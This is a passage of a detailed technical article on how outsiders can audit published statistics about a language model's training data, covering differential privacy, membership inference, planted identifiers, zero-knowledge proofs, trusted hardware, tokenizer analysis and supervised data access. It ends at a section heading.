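This is too weak for a lawsuit. Forensic statisticians divide the probability of a result if a claim is true by its probability if the claim is false, and *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) cites a ratio above 10 as the usual threshold for "strong evidence". Differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε, so a result could count as strong evidence that the developer used the novel only if the release's ε were above 2.3.

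Her chances improve if the unit is a document and the corpus contains many copies of her book that the developer has not removed.

### Large sources are easier to detect

Suppose the developer publishes the number of documents it took from a publisher with 100,000 articles online, using a document as the unit and ε = 1. The noise has a 95% chance of changing this count by less than 3, so the publisher can easily tell whether the crawler collected everything or nothing. If the publisher had licensed only 60,000 articles, a count near 100,000 would also show that the developer had taken about 40,000 more.

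Much smaller sources can also be detected. A test that classifies a source as used when the count is above 6.2 wrongly flags an unused source 0.1% of the time and detects a source with nine documents 97% of the time. This helps a small magazine find out whether its work was used, but it is bad for a blogger with nine posts who would prefer not to be found.

The result changes if the publisher is the unit, because the developer then has to add enough noise to hide everything the publisher contributed. With a cap of 100,000 articles, the noise has a scale of 100,000, and the publisher's test is no better than the novelist's. It succeeds at most 13.6% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. Lowering the cap doesn't help, because it reduces both the count and the noise.

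Using the person as the unit is a reasonable compromise where the developer knows who wrote what. The domain table in the worked release could then show that the corpus includes work by about 500 people who wrote for a newspaper, while still hiding a one-author blog. The novelist still couldn't learn from the table whether her book was used, because it also has one author.

Even with very little noise, a source count doesn't identify which articles were used, and a count based on web addresses misses copies on other sites. If a developer took a newspaper's articles from a site that reposts them, the correct count for the newspaper's own domain could be zero.

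### Leaked test questions

The choice of unit also affects whether a release can show that a model trained on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the document is the unit. If 1,000 web pages each discuss one question, a count of pages containing benchmark questions will show that the questions were in the training data. But if all the questions and answers are in a single file, that file raises the count by only 1, and the noise hides the increase.

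Counting questions instead of documents doesn't solve this. One file can then change the total by 1,000, so the noise also needs a scale of 1,000. That much noise would hide a complete answer sheet, which may be the most damaging kind of leak.

There is little reason to protect a published benchmark, so the developer could report exactly which of its questions it found in the corpus. Researchers could then recalculate the model's score without those questions, which they could not do with only a count, even an exact one.

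### A noisy zero for a pirated library

Suppose a developer says it used no pirated library and publishes a count of zero pirated books, with the book as the unit and ε = 1. If the corpus contained one such book, there would still be an 18% chance that the noise would bring the count to zero or below. With three books, the chance would be 2.5%. The published count is good evidence that the corpus didn't include a library of half a million pirated books, but it can't establish that the corpus contained none.

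If the whole library is the unit of privacy, even that evidence is lost. The noise would need a scale of about 500,000, and a noisy count of zero or below would occur 18% of the time with the entire library in the corpus and 50% of the time without it.

The count also includes only the books that the developer recognised as pirated. Other pirated books may have arrived in a dataset bought from another company or in a crawl of ordinary web pages. A developer that hadn't traced where those files came from could honestly report zero.

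### Could a developer exempt published books?

A developer could exempt certain works from the privacy guarantee and say exactly whether it used them. A novel sold in bookshops, for example, needs little privacy, but it can be hard to decide which works to exempt. A book with an ISBN, the standard number that identifies a published edition, is an easy case. A memoir self-published under a pseudonym is harder, and a personal blog is harder still.

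The rule for exempting works should depend on public facts, such as a book's ISBN, and not on whether the work is in the corpus. If a developer exempted only the books it had used, anyone could tell from the list of exemptions which books it had and hadn't used.

Developers should probably not make the rule, since they could exempt the works they had licensed and cite privacy for the rest. Authors could decide about their own books, but they may disagree with their publishers. The EU's disclosure form is a partial precedent. The European Commission asks for more detail about public datasets because their contents are already public. But if a provider obtained a private dataset from a third party without a licence from the rightsholders, it has to name the dataset only if the dataset is publicly known. A regulator could write a similar rule for individual works and let authors opt out.

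An exemption would remove the privacy objection, but the risk of copyright lawsuits would still discourage developers from giving exact answers.

### Asking the developer or searching the corpus

The European Commission recommends an "upon request" mechanism, in which rightsholders ask a provider about web domains that its public summary does not list. This could protect privacy fairly well, because the provider can give a site's owner an exact answer without telling anyone else. The provider would first have to check that the person asking owns the site.

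However, providers have no legal duty to grant such requests, according to Scottish Legal News' *The EU’s AI training data template*. The requests are also limited to works that rightsholders "have made available on specific internet domains". A novelist who has never put her book online has no domain to ask about, even if a pirate site has a copy.

Anyone can search a corpus that the developer has published. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) needed documents that OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had not been trained on. They searched all 13 parts of its released training data, about 8.3 tebibytes, for passages of at least 40 words that matched their candidate documents, and removed 156 documents that overlapped.

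A search like this can support a "no" as well as a "yes", so it is better than a noisy count for checking a provenance claim. It can still miss paraphrases and short passages. One question in GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems, is about a girl selling clips to her friends. It is only 31 words long, so a 40-word search would not find it on its own.

A developer that keeps its corpus private could let people search it instead. But unlimited exact searches would let people look for someone's phone number or a sentence from a private letter, so the developer would need to restrict searches to exempt works or to material that searchers can prove is theirs.

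### Lists of works from lawsuits

The most detailed public answer about books came from a lawsuit that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors filed against Anthropic in 2024. The judge found that training on copyrighted books was legal but that the company had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that the decision relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model.

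Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a second judge approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, after authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books.

Since October 2025, authors have been able to search the Anthropic settlement's list of works by title, author, publisher or ISBN (Somers, 2025, *Anthropic Settlement Website Launches Searchable Database of Works, Claims Portal*). This is far more useful to a novelist than a noisy count, because she can look up her own book. According to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the ISBNs and Amazon identifiers on the list generally came from the text of the downloaded files, the pirate libraries' own records and copyright registrations.

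If her book isn't on the list, though, she learns very little. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, says that Anthropic downloaded about 5 million books from Library Genesis and 2 million from Pirate Library Mirror. The list has 482,460 works, about 7% of the combined total. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or an Amazon identifier, and a US copyright registration that met certain deadlines. The list also leaves out duplicates. A book may also be missing because Anthropic's attempt to download it failed, according to *Frequently Asked Questions about the Anthropic/AI Settlement* from SFWA, an association of science fiction and fantasy writers.

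Some authors objected that the list was too short. One told the court that 40 of her novels shared a single registration and so counted as one work, according to Courthouse News' *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement*. The list records the books Anthropic downloaded, which may not be the same ones it used to train a particular model.

### Testing the model itself

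An outsider who can't see the corpus can look for traces of it in the model. Models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than similar text that wasn't in it, and membership inference tests rely on this difference. A privacy guarantee for the published tables doesn't limit these tests.

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (November 2026) describes one way to do this:

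1. Cut the document into chunks and measure how well the model predicts each one, using several statistics.
2. Combine the statistics into one score per chunk, using a formula fitted to documents already known to be in or out of the training data.
3. Compare each chunk with chunks from unused documents, then combine the results in a way that lets a few very suspicious passages count heavily.
4. Compare the whole document's score with the scores of other unused documents. If it beats all 99 documents in a comparison set, a result that extreme would occur by chance 1% of the time.

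The researchers tested the method on small open models with known training data.

| Documents | How the model trained on them | Detected with 1% false alarms | Detected with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pre-training | 15.6% | 23.0% |
| Synthetic educational text | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning, two passes | 53.5% | 82.1% |

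The test detected fewer than a quarter of the individual scientific papers the model had trained on, even with a 5% false-alarm rate. This is better than a test using a table at ε = 1, which could detect at most 13.6% at the same false-alarm rate, but a novelist would still probably get no useful answer.

Use of a collection is much easier to detect, because weak evidence from many documents adds up. When half of a collection of papers came from the training data, the framework detected a difference from unused papers about 75% of the time with 30 papers and every time with 100. It was much worse at identifying which papers were used in training, finding fewer than 10% of them when the expected share of false accusations was limited to 10%. A publisher could therefore have good evidence that a developer used its journals without being able to name most of the articles. *Excess Separability*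 (2026) describes the same pattern for benchmarks, where a single leaked question is nearly undetectable but a whole set is much easier to detect.

#### What one exposure does to a model

Banaei and colleagues measured the effect of a single document more directly. They repeated a late stage of OLMo 2's training, which covers 50 billion tokens, and replaced a small part of the data with their own documents. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and used a coin flip to choose which document in each pair to include. For comparison, they used the released OLMo 2 model, which was nearly identical but trained without the added documents.

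Even with this twin, which no real auditor would have, their main test detected only 3.8% of documents seen once, at a 1% false alarm rate. Their best variant, which set a separate threshold for each type of source, reached 31.4%. The test began to detect most papers somewhere between four and eight copies, so a widely copied novel should be easier to find than an obscure one.

With the twin, 13 matched pairs gave an auditor an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a 5% false alarm rate. An auditor who had only the published version of the model from before this stage would need 87 pairs. These results are encouraging for publishers, but they depend on the auditor having a closely matched unused document for every suspect one.

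#### The problem of finding a valid control

That assumption is the main weakness of membership inference as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can calculate the false alarm rate for an ordinary work in a large commercial model. An auditor would have to retrain the model without that work to see how it behaves, which is too expensive even for someone who knows the full training data.

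The usual substitute is text published after the developer stopped collecting data, which the model can't have been trained on. But newer articles mention newer events, so the model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. Unpublished drafts are a closer match, but a published work also influences what other people write.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical in which J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that was not trained on the novels would still predict the "Harry Potter" version better, because its training data included reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia. A test comparing the two versions would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the novels.

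Banaei and colleagues similarly found that scientific papers they never added to the training data also became easier for the model to predict, because it had trained on other papers from the same source. This shared gain was almost twice as large as the extra gain from training on a paper itself. The error guarantees of the November 2026 framework also hold only if the unused documents are a fair comparison for the suspect ones.

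#### Random strings as a control

Publishers can get around this problem by planting something random in their text before publication. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article. If a model has not trained on an article, that article's number has only a 1% chance of being among the 1% of possible numbers to which the model assigns the highest probability. The site therefore knows the false alarm rate without retraining anything. Publishers can also plant a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the wording. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* reports a 73.4% detection rate for planted marks at a 1% false alarm rate, using a model with 7 billion parameters and an injection rate of 10%.

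Planting marks can't help with text already in a corpus. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) points out that many web pages already contain random strings, such as shortened web addresses, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and the codes that software uses to identify files. An auditor can generate more strings in the same format and check whether the model assigns higher probability to the real ones.

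They took 100 real identifiers from each suspect dataset and generated 127 alternatives for each. Across four open models, they correctly flagged all 31 pairs of a model and data it had trained on, and raised no false alarms in seven pairs of a model and data it had not trained on. Seven checks are too few to establish a 1% false-alarm rate, but the randomness of the strings is a good mathematical reason to expect one. The method fails if the generated strings differ from the real ones even in capitalization, which caused false alarms in another experiment.

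An identifier may also appear on several websites, so a positive result shows that the model was trained on the string, though perhaps from a copy on another site. The method suits code repositories and web forums better than novels, which rarely contain such strings.

Rossi and colleagues adapted it to benchmarks by changing the numbers in GSM8K questions, for example from 48 friends to 46, and recalculating the answers. After they fine-tuned a small model on 100 questions, the test detected the training with a p-value of about two in a million. The altered questions are a weaker control because the question writers chose the original numbers by hand. A model might find 48 more natural than a random replacement even if it had never seen the question.

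#### Reciting the text, and ruling it out

The novelist's best chance of showing that her book was used may be to get the model to reproduce a passage from it word for word. Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound evidence if the passage is long and distinctive, such as two or three sentences that were not in the prompt. A plot summary is not enough, since the model could have learned the plot from reviews.

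A model that can't recite the book may still have been trained on it. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) makes the same point about membership tests in general, and proposes a separate test for data that a model has not used. The test ranks the documents in a collection by how hard they are for the suspect model to predict, then compares that ranking with another model's. If the suspect model was never trained on the collection, the two rankings should be similar, because both should mostly reflect how difficult the language is. A developer could use this to support a claim that it did not train on a particular pirated library, but it couldn't rule out a single book, because the test works on whole collections.

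## How could an auditor tell that the published figures are true?

Differential privacy doesn't require a table to be true. A developer that made up every number without opening the corpus would achieve perfect privacy, with ε = 0, because nobody's data could affect the result. An auditor therefore needs answers to four separate questions:

- Did the developer compute the figures from the data it says it used?
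- Did it draw the noise honestly?
- Did the model train on anything else?
- Does the procedure deliver the stated epsilon (ε)?

Good answers to all four still wouldn't show that the labels are right, since a developer can honestly count a classifier's mistakes.

### What noise can hide

The developer has to keep the noise secret, so nobody else can tell whether it drew the noise at random or picked a convenient value. Biswas and Cormode (2023), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, warn that this gives a dishonest curator a "perfect alibi".

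Noise can best hide a false figure when the category is small. Suppose 400 passages in some language describe a doctor who is a woman and 600 describe one who is a man, and the developer is supposed to add random noise with a scale of 1,000 to each count. The developer could instead add 200 to the women's count and report both as 600. Random noise would add 200 or more about 41% of the time, so the women's figure would look normal even to someone who knew the true count.

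A developer could also draw the noise several times and publish the result it likes best, which would skew the figure and break the privacy guarantee. A single draw raises a count by more than twice the noise scale about 7% of the time, but the largest of ten draws does so about half the time.

The noise added for privacy is too small to explain a large lie. If a developer says that 8% of a 10-trillion-token corpus is not English and the real share is 20%, the gap is 1.2 trillion tokens, while the noise in the worked release had a scale of 25,000 tokens. But the developer wouldn't need to blame the noise, because nobody outside the company could compare the table with the corpus. For large categories, this is a much bigger problem than the noise.

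### Proving a noisy count without showing the data

Biswas and Cormode propose that the curator publish a zero-knowledge proof with each figure. The proof shows a reader that the figure equals a count of some sealed data plus fairly drawn noise, and it reveals nothing else.

The seal is a commitment, which works like a locked box with a number inside. Nobody can see the number, and the developer can't change it later. To seal a number x, the developer picks a random number r and publishes

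C = g^x × h^r

where g and h are public values in a number system in which working backwards from C is too hard for real computers. Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them:

(g^x₁ × h^r₁) × (g^x₂ × h^r₂) = g^(x₁+x₂) × h^(r₁+r₂)

An auditor can therefore add up sealed numbers without opening any of them. To count the Finnish documents in a corpus, the protocol would work like this:

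1. The developer seals a 1 for each Finnish document and a 0 for every other document, and publishes the commitments.
2. It picks a long series of secret bits, seals them, and proves that each is a 0 or a 1 without revealing which.
3. The developer and the auditor together generate an equally long series of public random bits. For each bit, both seal a random number, then open the seals and derive the bit from the sum. The bit is fair as long as one of them chose at random.
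4. Wherever the public bit is 1, the developer flips its secret bit.
5. The developer adds the flipped and unflipped bits to the true count. It publishes the total, along with a second number that combines the random values from all the seals.
6. The auditor makes the same flips on the sealed bits, multiplies all the commitments together and checks that the product matches the two published numbers.

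The auditor can flip a committed bit v without seeing it, because dividing g by the commitment to v gives a commitment to 1 − v.

The adjusted bits serve as the noise. Among n fair bits, the number of 1s is usually close to n/2, so readers can subtract n/2 from the published total to estimate the true one. The developer can't rig the noise because it seals its secret bits before it sees the public ones, and those bits stay sealed so that the auditor can't remove the noise.

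#### What the proof costs

Biswas and Cormode timed the protocol on an Apple Mac for a count over a million records, using 262,144 secret bits. The stages they measured took about 19 seconds in total, excluding the time to send messages. Proving and checking that each secret bit was 0 or 1 took most of that time.

The main operation in sealing a label took 35 microseconds on the Mac, so sealing one yes-or-no label for each of a billion documents would take about ten hours. A company that can train a frontier model could easily spare that much computing time.

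#### Why the proof can't be unconditional

Biswas and Cormode also show that no protocol of this kind can withstand both a developer and an auditor with unlimited computing power. Intuitively, such an auditor could find the number inside a commitment that opens in only one way by trying every possibility, and if there were a second way to open it, such a developer could find it and cheat. The formal proof uses an earlier theorem that two such parties can't even toss a fair coin together.

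Ordinary Laplace noise protects people against attackers with any amount of computing power. A release with a proof attached relies on some mathematical problems staying hard to solve. That assumption is reasonable, but it makes the privacy guarantee weaker.

#### Who seals the data?

The more practical weakness is that the developer decides what to seal. Biswas and Cormode designed their protocol mainly for people who send in their own data and publish their own commitments, so that a curator can't drop or alter anyone's answer undetected. People who write web pages do neither, so a developer could leave a pirated library out of the sealed data, or label Finnish documents as English, and the proof would still pass.

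Sealing would still be useful, because it would stop the developer from changing its account later. If the developer published its commitments before anyone asked a question, a court or regulator could later make it open some of them.

#### Faster proofs

Sun and He (2025) made these proofs much faster in *VDDP*. They report that Biswas and Cormode's protocol takes more than 30 minutes for a single count at ε = 0.001, because more noise requires many more secret bits. Their method produces a whole-number version of Laplace noise by taking the difference between two random whole numbers. It draws each binary digit of those numbers separately, so doubling the noise adds only about one digit to each.

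Proofs were between 50 and about 4 million times faster, with the largest gains at the smallest values of ε. Some comparisons use estimated times for the older protocol because running it would have taken too long.

The noise level at ε = 0.001 is realistic because token counts need that much noise and more. The language table in the worked release uses noise with a scale of 25,000 tokens, which is what a simple count would need at ε = 0.00004. The faster method therefore makes the biggest difference for the kind of table an auditor would want.

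Other researchers have extended the idea to more kinds of release:

- Kwon and Fan (2025), in *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation*, cover medians, which could describe the typical length of a document. The method handled up to 7,000 entries, took minutes to produce a proof and less than a second to check it. It assumes that the people who supply the data are honest.
- *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a proposal to take the public random bits from a service run by the US standards agency NIST, which publishes 512 of them every minute. Anyone who trusts the service could then check a proof, even if they took no part in making it.
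- *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) combines shared randomness with zero-knowledge proofs for systems in which people add noise before sending in their data. That could work for a survey of chatbot users, but not for crawled web pages.

### Connecting the data to the model

An auditor learns little from a perfect count of sealed data if the model was trained on something else. Researchers have tried to verify that a model was trained on the sealed data, using statistical tests, cryptography and special hardware.

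#### Attesting the share of a group

In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) asked how a developer could show that its training data has a certain property, such as half the people in it being women, without revealing the data. They describe a method that takes little computation, one that takes much more, and a combination of the two.

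In the method that takes less computation, the auditor trains many small "shadow" models on its own data, some with the required share of women and some with other shares. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their first-layer parameters, and applies it to the developer's model. The developer has to hand over the model's parameters but not the training data.

The expensive method uses two servers run by companies that don't share data with each other. The developer splits every number x in its dataset into two random-looking parts that add up to x, and sends one part to each server. The servers jointly calculate the percentage of women in the dataset and train the model on the same split data, so the developer can't swap datasets after the check.

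Duddu and colleagues combine the two methods because the quick one makes too many mistakes and the slow one takes too much computation. An auditor can set the quick test to wrongly accept only 5% of the developers that should fail, and let rejected developers appeal using the slow test. Or it can set the quick test to wrongly reject only 5% of honest developers, and use the slow test to spot-check some of those that pass.

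The experiments used small models, including one that estimated age from X-rays of hands. For a frontier model, the auditor would have to train many shadow models of similar size, each of which might cost as much as the original. The auditor also needs its own data from the same distribution as the developer's, which is hard to get when the data mix is in dispute.

#### Proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training is more direct. The developer seals its dataset and proves that running a stated training procedure on it produces the model. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) describes a system that can also prove statistics about the sealed dataset. It handled 4 gigabytes of data, but the model was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds. Producing the proof took about 4,000 times as much computation as the training. At that rate, the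 proof for a model that takes three months to train would take a thousand years on the same computers.

Neural network training is harder to prove. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that Kaizen, a later system, needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, an old image-recognition network. Proving that a developer trained a model with differential privacy can take around 100 hours, even for a small standard set of images. They conclude that proving every step of a large language model's training is impractical with current methods.

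Their own system lets the developer prove a more modest claim about how well the model predicts test passages that the auditor chooses. The developer seals the model's parameters before the auditor chooses the passages, so the developer can't tune the model to do well on them. For passages of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion.

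A developer could prove how easily its model predicts a publisher's articles without handing over the model. An auditor could use that proof for membership inference, but it wouldn't prove what the model trained on, and finding a fair comparison would be as difficult as usual.

A similar proof could show that a public classifier gave each document its label. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that can prove a public model's output on private data. At 41 seconds per document, proving a billion labels would take 1,300 years of computing, but proving a random sample of 10,000 would take about five days.

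Allen and colleagues also describe ZkAudit, which would suit an auditor well. The developer seals its data and model once and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can then ask for any calculation on the sealed data, and the developer proves each answer. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way to prove that a chatbot's answer came from a model fine-tuned on an approved dataset.

Even a complete proof of training would leave some loopholes. If training started from an existing model, the proof wouldn't cover the data used to train that model. A developer could also train one model on pirated books, have it generate synthetic text, and train a second model only on that text. The proof for the second model would be valid, and its dataset would not include the pirated books.

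#### Trusted hardware

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that other software on the machine can't read or alter. The chip signs a certificate identifying the program it ran, a process called attestation. A developer could run its counting program there and publish a certificate that ties the table to a particular program and a digital fingerprint of the data.

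Allen and colleagues suggest training whole models this way, so that each model comes with a certificate showing who supplied the data and how the training worked. Trusted hardware can also certify that a program fetched its data from a particular website, so a developer could show that it downloaded a stated version of Common Crawl.

This needs far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, so it seems the most plausible way to cover a frontier corpus. But the auditor has to trust the chip. Bontekoe, Karastoyanova and Turkmen (2023), in *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing*, point out that users can't rule out undetectable tampering and that researchers have broken such hardware before. A developer that owns the machines also has physical access to them, and may have a reason to cheat. Allen and colleagues add that secrets can leak through side channels, such as timing, and that programs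 that move a lot of data run less efficiently. Training on trillions of tokens would have this efficiency problem.

#### How far this is from a frontier corpus

The largest frontier corpora have more than 10 trillion tokens of text, or about 40 terabytes at four bytes per token. That is 10,000 times the size of the dataset in Policharla's example.

| Method | What it can show | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
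| Verifiable count (Biswas and Cormode) | A noisy count matches the sealed data | 1 million records |
| Property attestation (Duddu and colleagues) | The training data has a required share of some group | Small models, such as an X-ray classifier |
| Proof of training (Policharla) | A model comes from the sealed data | Logistic regression on 4 gigabytes |
| Proof of training (Kaizen, reported by Liang and colleagues) | A neural network comes from the sealed data | VGG-11, at 15 minutes per step |
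| Proof of evaluation (Liang and colleagues) | How well a sealed model predicts chosen text | 13 billion parameters |

A developer could probably prove today that it counted the sealed labels correctly and generated the added noise correctly, but it could not use cryptography to prove that a frontier model was trained on exactly the documents those labels describe.

### Clues that outsiders can check

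Auditors don't need the developer's help to look for evidence that contradicts a published table. One useful source is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before a model processes it, because many developers publish theirs.

A common type of tokenizer starts with single characters or bytes. It finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore shows which pairs were most common in the sample. Different languages favour different pairs, so the order also contains information about the sample's mix of languages.

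Suppose a sample contains only English and Finnish, and an auditor has measured how often certain pairs appear per thousand characters in each. These figures are invented:

| Pair | English | Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| th | 30 | 1 |
| en | 10 | 20 |
| is | 11 | 18 |
| ou | 25 | 2 |

Let a be the English share of the sample. If the tokenizer merged "th" before "en", then "th" was at least as common in the whole sample:

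30a + 1(1 − a) ≥ 10a + 20(1 − a)

So a is at least 49%. If the tokenizer also merged "is" before "ou", the same calculation shows that a is at most 53%. A real tokenizer has thousands of merges, and each one gives many such inequalities. The auditor can use linear programming to find the mix that best fits these inequalities, much as an attacker can use linear programming to rebuild a database from its totals.

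Hayase and colleagues introduced this method in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024). They estimated that about 39% of the training text for GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that code made up about 60% of the training text for GPT-3.5's. In 2025, Tong and colleagues published tests for whether a particular dataset was used to train a tokenizer, which is closer to a provenance claim.

These results describe the sample used to train the tokenizer, and the model may have trained on a different mix. A developer may reuse an old tokenizer, or include more text in small languages so that the tokenizer handles them well. If a company's table said that 8% of its corpus was not English and the estimate from its tokenizer was 39%, an auditor would have good reason to ask for an explanation, but the gap would not prove that the company had lied. A developer could avoid the question by keeping the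 merge list private.

Auditors can also compare a table with other public evidence. If the developer names a version of Common Crawl, anyone can count the languages in it, although the developer's filtering may have changed the mix. Membership inference on a large collection can show that a model trained on a source missing from the table. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because these tests often miss data that the model did train on.

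### Testing the stated epsilon

The stated ε could be wrong even if every figure is reported honestly. The proof may contain an error, like the one an AI agent found in a partition selection algorithm, or the software may not do what the proof assumes. Ordinary computer arithmetic can also leak information, because Laplace noise should be able to take any value but computers store only a limited set of numbers. A published figure might then be possible if the true count is 412 but not if it is 411, which would reveal that the woman's document from the earlier example was counted. Sun and He use whole-number noise partly to avoid this problem.

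An auditor can test the software by running it many times on an invented corpus, with and without a particular document. The definition of differential privacy limits how well anyone can tell the two cases apart, and rearranging that limit gives

ε ≥ ln((success rate − δ) / false alarm rate)

Suppose the published count passes some threshold in 400 of 1,000 runs with the document and in 50 of 1,000 runs without it. The ratio is 8, so ε is estimated to be at least about 2.1, or about 1.7 after allowing cautiously for chance. If the developer had claimed ε = 1, the test would refute the claim.

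If the test finds nothing, the claim may still be false. The auditor may have chosen the wrong document or threshold, and the number of runs limits what a test can find. Even if the count passed the threshold in all 1,000 runs with the document and in none of the 1,000 without it, the auditor could show only that ε is at least about 5.8. The test is also very unlikely to catch rare failures. If a program published the whole corpus once in every million runs, 2,000 runs would have a 0.2% chance of revealing it.

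Deliberate sabotage can be even harder to detect. Sun and He found in 2026 that someone could hide a backdoor in differential privacy software so that no outside test can reveal it. For example, the software could generate its noise from a secret key. The noise would look random to anyone without the key, but someone with the key could reproduce it and subtract it from the published figures.

Seeing the code helps an auditor. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) looks for bugs in differential privacy libraries using "grey-box" audits, in which the tester can see some of the software's inner workings. A zero-knowledge proof like Sun and He's goes further by showing that the developer used a specified method to generate the noise in the actual release. Anyone can then check the mathematics of that method.

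Testing a trained model is harder than testing a counting program, because the usual tests require the auditor to retrain the model or to decide at random which documents go into its training data. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, developed a test for models that are already public. The auditor needs some documents that the model trained on and some that it didn't, and has to correct for other differences between the two groups, such as their dates. Otherwise, the test could find a privacy leak in a procedure that ignored its data completely. The corrected test gave useful lower bounds on privacy loss for models as large as GPT-2-small, which is tiny by current standards.

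Testing the software cannot show whether the developer applied the privacy unit correctly. A developer may promise ε = 2 per person and prove that it added the right noise, but if its records treat one woman's three usernames as three people, her actual guarantee is the weaker ε = 6. To find that mistake, an auditor would have to know who wrote the text.

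## Would supervised access to the data serve auditors better?

An auditor with direct access to the corpus could check whether the developer had counted one person's three usernames as three people. The auditor could also read a sample of documents to check their labels, or search for a pirated library. Frontier developers are unlikely to hand over their whole corpus, but they could let an auditor query the raw data under supervision.

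Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, use the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that allow an agreed use of information and prevent other uses. They divide the problem into five parts:

- input privacy, which lets someone run a calculation on data without seeing it;
- output privacy, which stops people from working backwards from the answer to the data;
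- input verification, which shows that the data came from the right source;
- output verification, which shows that the calculation ran as agreed;
- flow governance, which settles who controls how people use the information.

Differential privacy deals only with output privacy. An outside auditor can help with verification, but Bluemke and colleagues warn that each new overseer is another party that could misuse what it learns.

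| Arrangement | Who sees the raw data | Who can check the figures | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published table | The developer | Nobody else, unless the developer adds proofs | All the noisy figures |
| Remote queries | The developer | The auditor, if it trusts the developer to run its code honestly | Answers that the developer has approved |
| Secure facility | Approved visitors, on supervised computers | The visitors, using the tools provided | Findings that the developer has cleared |
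| Court inspection | The opposing side's lawyers and experts | Both sides' experts and the judge | Redacted filings and rulings |
| Auditors inside the company | The auditors, as far as their agreement allows | The auditors | A report that the company may be able to redact |

### Sending questions to the data

Two non-profits, the research group EleutherAI and the privacy software developer OpenMined, tested remote queries on a private training dataset. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes how an outside evaluator looked for information about biological agents without reading any of the documents. The evaluator searched for the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which are relatively benign, as stand-ins for more dangerous agents.

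The dataset had over 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web pages, but the UK's AI Safety Institute had supplied a non-public collection with a lot of material about the three agents. The process had five steps:

1. The evaluator studied mock data, which had the same structure as the real dataset but none of its contents.
2. The evaluator wrote search code and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI reviewed the code and could approve it or ask for changes.
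4. The approved code ran on the real data, which stayed with EleutherAI.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary.

The search used a standard method called TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is common in one document but rare in the others. In the results below, precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned.

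| Search term | Recall | Precision | Share of the dataset returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 57% | 21% | 0.03% |
| RSV | 60% | 11% | 0.03% |
| Subtilis | 79% | 79% | 0.01% |

OpenMined says the evaluation flagged roughly 60 documents. That is 0.03% of 200,000, so either the searches for RSV and influenza returned mostly the same documents or the figure covers only one search. Only about seven of the 60 documents returned for RSV would have been relevant. The search missed four in ten relevant documents, and many of those it missed were about products and reagents.

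The test showed, as intended, that an outsider could learn whether a private dataset contained certain information. But the researchers could calculate precision and recall only because they already knew which documents were relevant. OpenMined warns that an evaluator can't easily measure either on hidden data, and recommends testing a search thoroughly elsewhere first. It also suggests that a developer could release a few documents to help explain the errors.

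In this test, the data's privacy depended on EleutherAI's staff noticing if the code or the results revealed too much, which is demanding when an evaluator can submit any program. Differentially private noise would have protected the data without relying on their judgement. At ε = 1 for each count, with the document as the privacy unit, the noise would usually have changed each total by less than 3. That is small compared with the search's own error, since it returned about 60 documents for RSV and only about 11 were relevant.

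The evaluator also had to trust EleutherAI to run the approved code on the promised data. OpenMined left proof of this to future work.

#### Proving that the approved code ran

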